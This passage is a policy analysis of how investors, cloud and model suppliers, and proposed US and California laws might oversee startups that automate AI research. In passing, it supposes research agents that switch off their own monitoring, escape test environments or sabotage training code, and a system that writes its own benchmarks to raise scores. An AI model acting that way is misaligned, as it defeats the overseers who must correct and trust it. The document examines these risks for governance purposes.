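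The Act lets the Commission adjust the 10^25 threshold, or add benchmarks and other indicators, without a new law, to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. The Commission could use that power to cover efficient models like those the startups hope to build. The EU would probably have to change the Act to cover models that a company uses only for its own research, and even then the rules would apply only where there was some connection to Europe. The Commission's strongest penalty is to take a model off the European market, which would not stop an American startup from using the model in the United States.

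## Investors, cloud providers and model suppliers

Investors and suppliers can set conditions by contract, whatever a startup's revenue, location or training computation. A venture capital fund can withhold its money until a company hires a security chief, and a developer that rents out its model can block requests it objects to. Recursive, Discovery Loop and Mirendil need money and chips from other companies, and probably some models too. These conditions could therefore apply to them long before any law does, but their investors have not announced any safety conditions. The closest thing to a rule on automated AI research came from a model supplier, Anthropic, in June 2026.

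### What an investor can demand

A venture investor usually buys a minority of a company's shares and negotiates a contract that gives it some say in how the company is run. The contract could include safety conditions at several points. Some of the investor's powers end when it pays for the shares.

| Power | Possible safety condition | After the investor pays |
|---|---|---|
| Due diligence: the investor examines the company before deciding | Show how the company tests its research agents and shuts them down | Ends |
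| Closing conditions: the company must do certain things to get the money | Appoint someone responsible for safety | Ends |
| Representations and warranties: the company vouches for certain facts | State that it logs everything its agents do | Covers the facts on the day of the deal, though the investor can sue later if they were false |
| Covenants: the company makes promises about the future | Publish a safety framework within six months | Continues for as long as the contract provides |
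| Information rights: the company sends the investor regular reports | Report break-ins and serious agent failures | Usually continues until the company goes public |
| Board seat: the investor chooses a director | Put large training runs to a board vote | Usually continues until the company goes public |
| Veto rights: certain decisions need the investors' consent | Add using a new model as a researcher to the list | Usually continues until the company goes public |
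| Staged funding: the investor pays in installments | Pass an outside audit before the next installment | Ends with the last installment |

In ordinary contracts, investors' rights to receive reports and veto decisions protect their investment. The reports are mostly accounts and budgets, and the vetoes cover matters such as issuing new shares or selling the company. An investor that wants a safety clause needs to ask for it before signing, because adding one later requires the company's agreement.

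Suppose a fund agrees to invest $500 million in a startup with hundreds of research agents. It pays half at signing and promises the rest once an outside tester confirms that the agents cannot switch off their own monitoring. If the startup fails the test, the fund can withhold the remaining $250 million. If the fund had instead paid everything at signing in return for one of five board seats, its director could raise the problem at a meeting and be outvoted four to one. The director would also have a duty to keep the company's secrets, which makes it hard to warn anyone outside.

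Investors can set new conditions at each funding round, and startups like these raise money again quickly. Mirendil announced its second round less than five months after its first. But a company with several offers can turn down the investor with the most demands. Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security* calls on investors to monitor companies for the whole life of an investment, which would maintain pressure on companies between rounds. Paladin is not among the announced investors in the three startups.

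### What investors ask about AI

Most venture investors don't seem to examine AI risks closely. Reframe Venture, which promotes responsible investing, surveyed 56 of them with two partner organizations between September 2025 and February 2026. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reports that 73% expected companies with stronger responsible AI practices to do better financially. But only 14%, about eight people, rated their own firm's assessment of AI risk as good, and 27% thought they had enough in-house expertise, according to ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*. UK Private Capital's *Field Notes from SuperReturn Venture* (2026) reports that fewer than half included responsible AI in due diligence.

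The industry as a whole may do worse than this. The sample was small, and investors who answer a survey on responsible AI are probably more interested in it than most. "Responsible AI" also covers privacy, bias and reliability, so an investor could examine all three without asking what happens if an agent gets out of its test environment.

UT Ventures' *AI Due Diligence Framework* (2026), from the University of Tennessee, shows what a careful investor might ask, such as whether a company can undo an agent's mistake and how fast, whether it has tested if attackers can hijack an agent with crafted text, and who is liable if an agent harms a customer. These questions suit a company that sells agents, but a research startup with no customers could answer most of them without discussing its main risks. An investor could adapt them, for example by asking how soon the startup would notice that an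 agent had sabotaged the training code, and whether it could restore a clean copy.

Radical Ventures, a co-lead investor in Discovery Loop, published its own method, Responsible AI for Startups (RAIS), in October 2023, just before the first AI safety summit, held in Britain. Morris and Rosenberg's *Underwriting Responsible AI* describes it as a risk register, a list of possible problems that the investor scores by likelihood and severity. RAIS covers social and ethical impact, compliance with regulations, and technical risk. It also suggests ways to reduce each risk, so that an investor can make sure the company has enough money to carry them out.

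*As AI funding booms, Radical Ventures launches new tool to help investors* (Hemmadi, 2023) describes RAIS as a spreadsheet in which investors judge for themselves how serious each risk is and how well the safeguards work. Its sample questions cover unintended uses that could hurt people, intellectual property, privacy, liability, and how much scientific evidence there is that a product works. Neither account of RAIS mentions AI that improves AI.

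An investor could add that risk to its risk register. Many registers score likelihood and harm from one to five and multiply them. "An agent breaks into an outside computer" might get a 3 for likelihood and a 4 for harm, for a score of 12. If the startup cut its agents off from the internet, the likelihood might fall to 1 and the score to 4. The investor would then budget for a separate network. But multiplying gives a very unlikely catastrophe (1 × 5) the same score as a frequent nuisance (5 × 1), so this method works badly for the most severe risks.

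Radical did not set a score at which an investor should decline to invest. Morris and Rosenberg want RAIS to support an investment committee's thinking, not to serve as a checklist. Radical told Hemmadi that it had declined to invest in some startups because of AI safety risks, which suggests that its questions sometimes affect its decisions. Radical didn't say how many startups it had turned down or which ones, and those it turns down can try another fund.

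Radical also signed a set of voluntary commitments from Responsible Innovation Labs, a nonprofit coalition of investors and technology executives. Nearly three dozen venture firms had signed by November 2023, according to InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* (2023). The commitments include forecasting an AI product's risks and benefits and testing that it is safe. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that they come with a guide for startups and investors on how to carry out each one.

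Some in the industry ridiculed the signatories. Ben's Bites' *Responsible Innovation Lab* reported that they were "getting roasted left and right" and that people on X were treating their names as a list of investors to avoid. A fund known for asking difficult questions may see fewer of the best deals.

Soon after California passed its AI law, National Law Review's *California's SB 53 and Emerging AI Regulation* (October 2025) predicted that investors would start asking small companies for safeguards similar to the law's, including protection for model weights, and would write them into contracts. Investors may have done this privately, but the three startups evidently did not have to publish a safety framework to raise their money.

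### What the startups' investors have said

GV has said the most about safety, though very little. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* praises the founders' "humility and commitment to safety" and mentions their work on rainbow teaming, a method for finding prompts that make a model misbehave. It doesn't mention any test that Recursive has to pass or any right for GV to check. GV also expects Recursive's system to write its own benchmarks and rewrite its own code. A system that chooses its own tests could improve its scores without becoming safer, so Recursive's investors would need tests written by someone else.

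Andreessen Horowitz, which co-led Mirendil's first round, treats one safety measure as a reason to invest. Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June 2026 with limits on helping users with advanced AI research. In *Investing in Mirendil*, Bornstein and Aubakirova (2026) write that the model "blocked advanced AI research alongside safety risks like bioweapons and cyberattacks". They cite this as an example of why large laboratories have little economic incentive to share their research tools with competitors, and conclude that an independent company should build such tools. They expect Mirendil's system to make "more and more progress without human intervention" but don't discuss how anyone would supervise it.

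This fits the views of the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen. Hemmadi reported that in an October 2023 manifesto, Andreessen listed "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the forces hostile to progress. A startup that dislikes one investor's safety questions can therefore find another large investor who is unlikely to ask them.

Kleiner Perkins has backed Mirendil twice and Discovery Loop once. In the firm's June post on Mirendil, partner Mamoon Hamid looks forward to a system that continually improves itself "toward any goal you point it at". He doesn't say whether Mirendil should refuse any goals. He also works with Anthropic and Discovery Loop, according to *Mamoon Hamid*, the firm's page on his investments. He could encourage the startups to copy Anthropic's safety practices, but they may hesitate to tell him much about their research if he also advises a competitor.

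Radical's announcement, *Our Investment in Discovery Loop*, is the most surprising because Aaron Rosenberg, who wrote it with Jacobs, helped introduce RAIS in 2023. They expect the company to need the most advanced models and the largest computing systems, but they mention neither safety nor RAIS. Radical may still have used the spreadsheet. It had little time, since Jacobs wrote that week that the founders had presented their plans "just a few weeks back". It also had little to inspect, because a company that new has no finished model or research agents to test. At that stage, due diligence can examine only the founders and their plans, so any useful safety condition would have to apply later, through covenants, reports or staged payments.

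The venture firm General Catalyst lists Khosla Ventures, Discovery Loop's other lead investor, as a member of Responsible Innovation Labs, but being a member doesn't mean a firm has signed the group's AI commitments. Dean reports that individual investors in the round include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who has often warned that it could threaten humanity. But people who buy small stakes rarely get a board seat or regular reports.

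Investment contracts are private, so any of these investors may have negotiated safety terms. If they did, outsiders cannot tell whether the startup is keeping to them.

### Whether commitments pass from investor to startup

Alphabet, Nvidia and Amazon have all made public safety commitments. If these covered the companies they fund or supply, the startups would be under some of the same rules as Google.

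The Seoul commitments and the White House accord cover only the signatories' own work. An earlier text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), also concerns the signatories' own models and systems. It recognizes that "different AI actors have different responsibilities" depending on their roles, but does not set separate duties for investors or chip suppliers. Nvidia signed that version, and Google and Amazon had made similar promises two months earlier.

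Signatories of the Seoul commitments promised to consider how customers might use their models. That promise does not cover Amazon's contract with Recursive, because Amazon is supplying computers for Recursive's own system. The Seoul text contains no commitment for cloud companies to assess their customers' models.

A signatory could extend its commitments by promising to invest only in AI developers with a published safety framework. Even a minority investor can do this, because it can refuse to invest. Alphabet could have included such a condition in each of its three deals. But if Alphabet, Nvidia and Amazon agreed to deny money or chips to startups without frameworks, competition authorities might see the agreement as an attempt by large companies to keep out rivals.

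Competition also limits what a signatory can learn after it invests. Startups often refuse to share technical information with an investor that competes with them, and Google competes with all three. Google has people who could judge whether a research agent is dangerous, but the startups have good reason not to give them access to their agents. An ordinary venture fund may get more access but have less of the expertise needed to judge the danger.

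### Cloud providers

Cloud companies rent out the chips that most startups use, and their standard terms let them suspend customers who break the rules. Amazon's acceptable-use policy forbids customers to break the law, attack other computer systems or promote violence, among other things. It does not restrict how powerful a model customers can build or how much of the research they can automate. Recursive would therefore violate the policy if one of its agents broke into another company's server, but not if the agent doubled the speed of Recursive's research.

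A contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars may have custom terms. Amazon and Recursive announced that they would also develop infrastructure together for large-scale automated research. That would be a good opportunity to build in logs that agents cannot change or a way to shut down all agents at once. The announcement mentions the security of Amazon's cloud but no such controls.

Cloud providers could notice a large training run without reading a customer's code. They know how many chips a customer rents and for how long, so they can estimate the most computation it could have done. They may also be able to see how much data moves between chips. Training one large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while small experiments that each run on a single chip require almost no exchange. So Amazon might be able to tell whether Recursive was training one model above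 10^26 FLOP or running many small experiments. But the small experiments might be the riskier work, and traffic between chips would not reveal what an agent was doing. A startup could also divide its work among several providers, so that none saw the total.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud companies collect some of this information. They would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when one trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule was not yet final in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the Biden executive order that had called for the training reports. It would not have covered these startups anyway, because it was limited to foreign customers. Under a similar rule for American customers, the government could learn about a large model that a startup never released.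 The state laws don't provide that information for small developers.

### Model suppliers

Large laboratories also restrict what customers may do with their models. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* forbid using its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". OpenAI's terms have a similar restriction. Dina says such terms prevent outsiders from automating AI research the way the large laboratories do.

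That goes somewhat further than Anthropic's wording. A biology laboratory that used Claude to improve a small model of drug targets would probably not be competing with Anthropic, but a startup that used Claude agents to write the training code for a general coding model probably would be, even if the new model never learned from Claude's outputs. The startup would then need Anthropic's permission.

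The clause protects Anthropic's business, so it is a poor substitute for a safety rule. It bars even careful competitors but not reckless companies in other markets. Anthropic could also exempt a competitor without requiring any safeguards. It can enforce the terms only if it finds out what the customer is building.

In June 2026 Anthropic went further and built a restriction into the model. According to its technical report on Fable 5, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), the company had limited the model's usefulness for "frontier LLM development" (work on the most advanced language models). The examples were pretraining systems, systems for training across many chips, and AI chip design. Anthropic said it did this because recent models can speed up their own development. It added that its terms already banned using Claude to build competing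 models, but that a technical block "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms".

At first, the system switched some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model without telling users, according to Fortune (2026). After protests, Anthropic said the next day that it would make the restriction visible. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reports that the company changed to a classifier, a program that sorts requests, like the ones it used for other dangerous subjects. The article welcomes the quick change but says it did not fully restore users' trust.

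This restriction covers the startups' work more directly than any of the laws. It applies to the research itself, before a new model exists, regardless of the customer's funding. One of Anthropic's examples is building a pretraining system, which Mirendil's agents did for Mirendil-Base.

The limits are hard to define, though. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that there may be no clear border between developing frontier models and other AI research, including much safety work. A safety team studying how deception develops might need to pretrain a small model, and the classifier could wrongly flag this as an attempt to build a rival. Fortune reported that Andrej Karpathy, who wrote the small overnight research program and had joined Anthropic in May, called the new model's safeguards in general "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

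Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, proposed the opposite rule. He said the laboratory with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else should have access. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. His argument shows that Anthropic's restriction does not apply to Anthropic itself, the company best placed to speed up AI research. But his rule would not necessarily stop the frontier from advancing, because Mirendil could use Anthropic's best model to build a better one. Mirendil would then have to stop using its new model for frontier work, and the next company could use that model to build a still better one.

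A startup can also avoid a supplier's restrictions by downloading an open model and running it on its own chips. No supplier can then see its requests or cut it off. Bornstein and Aubakirova write that Chinese models currently meet the need for strong open models. These models may be less capable than the best closed ones, but a startup can train them further for its own kind of research. Once it has a good model of its own, as Mirendil now does, it no longer needs a supplier for that work. A supplier that refuses to help may slow a startup at first and give it a stronger reason to become independent.

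### The case for private pressure and its limits

Private rules have advantages over laws. Anthropic introduced its restriction on AI research with a product release and changed it a day later, while California's first review of the definitions in its law comes more than a year after the law passed. An investor can ask to see a research model that a company never plans to release and that a regulator may not know exists. Neither a model supplier nor an investor has to wait for a model to cross a compute threshold.

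Investors have the most influence when a startup badly needs their money, and these startups had plenty of offers. Investors wanted to put more into Discovery Loop's round than the company would take, so if one had insisted on an outside audit, the founders could have replaced it with another. Investors in general face this problem with the largest deals. In 2025, half of the money in American venture deals went into just 0.05% of them, according to the industry's trade association (NVCA, 2026). A few lead investors acting together could therefore set conditions for a large share of all venture funding, but they usually compete to get into the same deals.

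Investors also don't bear the full cost of an accident. Suppose a fund has a $100 million stake in a startup. Pausing research for six months to improve monitoring of the startup's agents would reduce the fund's expected profit by $20 million. It would also remove a 1% chance of an accident that destroys the company and does $10 billion of damage to other people. On average, the pause would prevent $100 million of damage to others, five times its cost to the fund. But the fund can lose only its stake, so the pause would save it an average of $1 million (1% of $100 million) in accident losses. A fund that considered only its own returns would oppose the pause because that is less than the $20 million in lost profit.

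Guides for investors tend to avoid this conflict by arguing that safety is profitable. The World Economic Forum's *Responsible AI Playbook for Investors* (2024), for instance, presents responsible AI as a way to reduce risk and promote growth. That is often true of products, since customers leave a company whose agents lose their data. The argument is less convincing for research inside a company with no customers, where a faster and less careful rival may win.

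The pension funds and endowments that fund venture firms have a better reason to care, because a large pension fund owns shares across the whole economy, and an accident that did $10 billion of damage elsewhere could hurt its other investments. *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI* (Fehlinger, 2025) describes a study in which 75% of the American and European backers surveyed saw harm from AI and data technology as a significant long-term investment risk.

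But these backers don't deal with the startups directly. They can question the venture firm, mainly when it asks them to invest in its next fund. About half of the investors in Reframe Venture's survey expected responsible AI to come up then. A venture firm may raise a new fund only every few years, while Mirendil produced its first large model in three and a half months.

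## Proposals to cover small developers, and the case against

Lawmakers could cover the startups by changing the trigger for a rule to how much a company spends on research, what its AI can do when tested, or how much of its research runs without people. Each trigger would cover a different set of companies, and some would burden small firms that pose no danger.

In 2024, before any of the three startups existed, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which applied to models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to assess their models' risks, add safeguards and hire outside auditors. The bill also prohibited releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to a California State Assembly analysis. It had no revenue test, so a startup that spent $170 million on one very large model would have had all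 of these duties before it sold anything.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models. He warned that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed the current law, which places most duties only on companies with over $500 million in revenue. It requires less of a startup with a very large model than the vetoed bill did, and it still doesn't cover small models.

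### Spending by the whole company

A rule could apply to companies instead of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest case for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and say a law could instead count only spending on computing.

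This kind of test suits automated research because it counts failed experiments, the agents' computing and the researchers' pay. It also avoids a problem that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe. Suppose a model above a compute threshold discovers a better design, and the company uses it to train a second model below the threshold. Anyone writing a rule based on models has to decide whether the second model counts because the first helped design it, and whether the answer changes if people did much of the work. A rule based on spending covers the company either way.

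It can also deal with dangers that don't come from any particular model, such as an employee who sabotages the company's monitoring or a thief who steals a training method. Magic's V5 used a training method 24 times as efficient as the previous one, and a rival with more chips might want that method more than the model.

At $1 billion, though, the test would probably not cover any of the three startups. The table shows what each would spend per year if it spread the money it has raised evenly over time.

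| Startup | Raised | Spent in one year | Spent over two years | Spent over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | $650 million | $650 million | $325 million a year | $217 million a year |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $600 million a year | $400 million a year |
| Mirendil | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $600 million a year | $400 million a year |

Discovery Loop and Mirendil would pass $1 billion only if they spent more than five-sixths of their money in one calendar year. Recursive could not pass it without raising more money. A threshold of $200 million would cover all three companies at any of these rates, as long as nearly all the money went to research.

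Ball and Ramakrishnan want a high threshold because it spares startups and lets regulators concentrate on a few companies. They admit that it could leave out too much if dangerous abilities spread to companies behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer to this. They raise the possibility of separate rules for those companies, if there are few enough of them. The three startups meet that condition for now, since each has announced its funding and has well-known founders. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that the number would stay manageable for long once dangerous abilities were widespread.

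A company could try to stay below the threshold by dividing its research among several legal entities. American law already has ways to treat related companies as one, such as the tests of common control in banking regulation. More subtly, a company could give a cloud provider shares in return for cheap chips, which would lower its recorded spending without reducing its research. Lawmakers could prevent that by valuing computing at published market prices, as New York's 2025 act did.

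Falling prices would also weaken a limit set in dollars. If the cost of computing halved, a company could do twice as much research for the same $200 million. A limit on the company's total research computation would avoid this. Recursive's cloud contract would pay for about 3 × 10^26 FLOP over three years. That is about 10^26 FLOP a year, ten times a company-wide limit of 10^25 a year.

But that total would have to leave out the computing used to serve customers. A firm that offered an open model with 50 billion active parameters would use 10^25 FLOP to produce 100 trillion tokens of answers, without doing any research.

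The sample wording covers only work toward models that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a typical human. Recursive's mission statement would make it hard for the company to deny that aim, while Mirendil could argue that its first model specializes in code. A biotech company that spent $300 million on a model of protein shapes would be exempt.

A high spending threshold imposes no compliance costs on harmless small firms, because they never reach it. Any harmless company the rule covers by mistake at least has a large budget.

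### Tested ability

A law could also apply to any company whose AI passes a test, for instance by doing AI research as well as a skilled engineer. Such a law would cover a startup that built a powerful model very cheaply. If the test were applied to the whole system, the law would also cover a startup that ran hundreds of agents on a rented model.

By their own accounts, Mirendil and Discovery Loop may already get as much help from AI as OpenAI's High level for self-improvement requires. Recursive is harder to place because Flint, a small model, probably could not do research at that level alone, but the in-house system that helped build it might.

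If a law covers only systems that score above a set level on a test of research ability, a company can avoid the law by not running the test. If that level were 50%, a startup that scored 48% in the spring would have a good reason not to test again in the fall. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a rule of this kind would discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities, even though the public depends on them to find those abilities. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by having a regulator run the tests, or by requiring every company above a spending threshold to test on a fixed schedule.

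The tests are also unreliable. Dangerous abilities may appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) critiques a blueprint for federal AI rules and points out that the blueprint's outside audits and tests for severe risks rely on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". The dispute over whether Anthropic's research had sped up by a factor of 1.97 or 2 shows how hard it would be to base a law on research speed.

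Ball and Ramakrishnan would still consider a narrow version for developers whose models clearly show certain highly dangerous abilities. It would serve as a backup to another trigger. Similarly, the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the EU's compute threshold.

The cost to a harmless small firm depends on how it has to prove that it is harmless. A company that adapts an open model for accountants could cheaply run a few public tests, as in the first stage of METR's template, but a review as thorough as METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 would be far out of proportion to the risk.

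### How far the research runs without people

The most direct trigger is the activity itself. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, a post about the duties of company directors, defines recursive self-improvement by three conditions that lawmakers could borrow:

- the system makes lasting changes to the mechanisms that produce its intelligence, such as its own code or training procedure
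- each round of changes makes it better at changing itself
- people have only limited control over the loop.

The post suggests that directors ask whether a system can alter its own code or training from one release to the next without a person reviewing each material change. They should also ask whether the company logs the changes well enough to reconstruct them later. A regulator could put the same questions to a startup. Here is how the conditions might apply to five cases:

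| Case | Lasting changes to itself? | Gets better at improving itself? | Limited human control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's overnight program | No, it improves a separate small model | No | Yes |
| Mirendil's agents building Mirendil-Base | No, they built a new model | No | No, a researcher directed the work |
| Agents run on a company's model and build its successor, and a person reviews each major change | Yes | Possibly | No |
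| The same agents decide for themselves which changes to keep | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| A logistics company's routing agent rewrites its own scheduling code overnight | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |

Mirendil may have moved from the second case toward the third, because it now runs agents on its own model every day. Discovery Loop says it is "starting to close the loop", and Recursive says its goal is a system that improves itself. None of the three has published enough about how people review the agents' work to show whether it meets the last condition.

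The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, is working on where to set the threshold for oversight. It began a project on self-improving AI in August 2026 with an initial grant of $875,000, in partnership with the Future of Life Institute. Its announcement, *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), points out that there is no agreement on which signs should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. The institute expects self-improvement to build up gradually through better models, tools and ways of coordinating agents. If so, there may be no single day when a company's ordinary research becomes self-improvement and a legal duty should begin.

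The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* aims to find actionable risk thresholds and develop ways to monitor systems that modify their own behavior, according to its project page. The first article in the series, Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, examines how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

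Asking about configurations makes sense because the same model can be an ordinary tool in one setup and part of a self-improving system in another. The third and fourth cases in the table could use identical models and chips and differ only in who decides which changes to keep. Neither a compute threshold nor a test of the model alone would detect that difference.

A company could try to avoid this trigger by having a person approve everything without reading it. Suppose 300 agents each propose ten changes a day. Reviewing each of the 3,000 changes for five minutes would take 250 hours, a full day's work for about 31 people, which would be most of Discovery Loop's staff. One employee could instead approve the whole batch with a click, and the company could claim that a person had reviewed every change.

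A law would therefore have to define review. It could require that reviewers have enough time and information to judge a change, and the authority to reject it. It could also require review only for important changes, though the company would then be the first to decide which changes those were.

A strict definition would miss much of what worries people about automated research if human direction were enough to keep a company outside the rule, because the company could still speed up enormously. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic's pace of progress roughly doubled while people were still directing the work, and that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio also questions what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" refers to. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving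 AI* (Scribner, 2026) describes a similar situation at OpenAI, where an employee said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI running experiments as people directed.

A loose definition would cover too many companies. The Stanford post warns that software firms of any size can now set up such loops with ordinary coding agents, and that the logistics company in the table might meet all three conditions without thinking of itself as an AI company. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a similar problem with a Texas bill on AI in important decisions. Its definition of a decision was so broad that an employer might have needed to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media.

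Lawmakers could protect small users by applying the activity test only above a minimum amount of research computing, such as 10^23 FLOP a year. A person who ran Karpathy's program on one chip every night for a year would use about 5 × 10^21 FLOP and be exempt, while Recursive could use a thousand times the minimum.

Some campaigners and politicians want to limit the activity rather than regulate it. In *We must pressure AI companies*, published in September, Brakel (2026), the Future of Life Institute's policy director, repeated a demand by the United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk, that countries press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. The statement makes no exception for small companies, but it doesn't define recursive self-improvement, which a law would have to do.

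California lawmakers went further on December 7, when they introduced bills that include a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. The bills would also strengthen human oversight, set safety standards and require plans for shutting down unsafe AI in an emergency, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). If it became law, the moratorium could affect the startups more than any existing rule, because they set out to build self-improving AI. Under the Stanford post's definition, Mirendil could probably still build a model the way it built Mirendil-Base. If lawmakers used a broader definition, the moratorium might stop that work and much of the research at the large laboratories.

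### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The summaries give more detail on these powers than on which companies count as frontier developers, so the last row of the table is partly inference.

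| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Representative Lori Trahan (revised version) | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | Government testing against binding standards before internal or external use |
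| Who does the testing | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Would it reach a startup with no revenue? | Probably not, if it still sorts developers by revenue | Perhaps, when the startup releases an advanced model | Perhaps, even if the startup keeps a frontier model in-house |

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft defined large frontier developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue and required them to hire a licensed auditor. The draft also set a revenue threshold for ordinary frontier developers, which the state laws don't do, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A startup with no revenue would have had no duties under either definition, however large its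 model.

In July the two representatives turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill that included audits and transparency reports for large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Its requirements depended on developer size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quoted Obernolte as saying it focused on "the largest developers and most advanced models" and another sponsor, Scott Franklin, as referring to a "handful of companies". The stated purpose of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* was federal oversight of both "the development and deployment" of frontier AI, so it was not limited to products on sale.

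Whether a law covers a company with money but no sales can depend on how the law measures size. The July bill would have created a public registry of developers in the "large" tier and above, and required them to disclose their owners to the Commerce Department, according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The post puts the value of Safe Superintelligence, a startup, at $32 billion. A registry based on revenue would leave out such a company if it had no sales, but one based on spending or valuation could include it.

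The July version also gave developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Three of the four types counted even if no one was harmed, so a startup covered by the bill would have had to report more than under the state laws.

Trahan's revised version is the least demanding of the three current proposals. It could still cover the startups if its sponsors measured company size by research spending instead of revenue, without changing anything else in the bill.

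The MONITOR Act works like a license. In September, before the bill came out, Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that independent monitors inside AI companies should be "a requirement of all companies". That suggests a wide scope, though he may have meant large companies that refuse to accept monitors voluntarily.

The license applies when a company releases a model, which fits the startups badly. Recursive would probably not have needed approval for a model as small as Flint. If it later built a much stronger model and used it only for its own research, it would not need approval unless it decided to release the model.

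The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that deals directly with automated research, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow. The center could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim believes would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

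Because the act requires tests before internal use, it could apply to a startup that had released nothing. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organizations had already called for closer examination of models before deployment "both internally and externally" and for mandatory, independent audits.

The sponsors' statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), refers to "frontier labs" and "frontier models" and mentions no revenue test. If the final text defines a frontier model by its ability, an efficient startup could be covered. If it uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the three startups would probably not be covered. A startup that used rented agents to develop many small models might not be covered either, because the center's power over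 the pace of research applies to frontier model development.

Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. Mirendil built its first large model in three and a half months, so it could in theory do so five more times before the rules applied. The Commerce Secretary, however, could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Liability could work well for a company with $1 billion, which can pay damages. It would work less well once the startup has spent most of its funding, when there may be little left for a victim to claim.

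### The case for leaving small developers out

Many of the costs of complying with a safety law are fixed. Suppose a safety officer, a lawyer and an audit together cost $1.5 million a year. That would be 30% of the budget of a firm that spends $5 million a year, 0.7% for Recursive if it spends $217 million, and 0.015% for a laboratory that spends $10 billion.

Delays also harm small companies more than large ones. If the government took three months to approve each model, a startup that needs three and a half months to build one would take almost twice as long to get it to customers. A large laboratory could keep selling its older models while it waited.

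Fixed costs are a good reason to exempt the $5 million firm, but a much weaker reason to exempt a company with $650 million or more. A law that based its threshold on research spending instead of revenue could exempt nearly every small business and still cover all three startups.

Rules can also protect companies that are already ahead. A new entrant has to hire compliance staff before it has any income, while a large laboratory can build on its existing safety teams. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* says compute thresholds are attractive "from a competition perspective" because they automatically exempt smaller developers.

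Dean Ball raises a related worry in his Hyperdimensional essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, that the cost and complexity of working with an outside verifier could keep new companies from entering the field. He also warns that large developers might gain influence over the verifiers, and that the two could then lobby together for rules that discourage newcomers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act tried to limit this second risk by requiring the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to report every year on whether auditors remained independent of the industry.

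Limiting automated research at large laboratories but not at startups would also give founders and investors a reason to move that research into new companies. Alphabet already owns shares in all three startups. A law could help small companies compete without exempting them, for example by subsidizing their audits or phasing in their duties as their spending grows.

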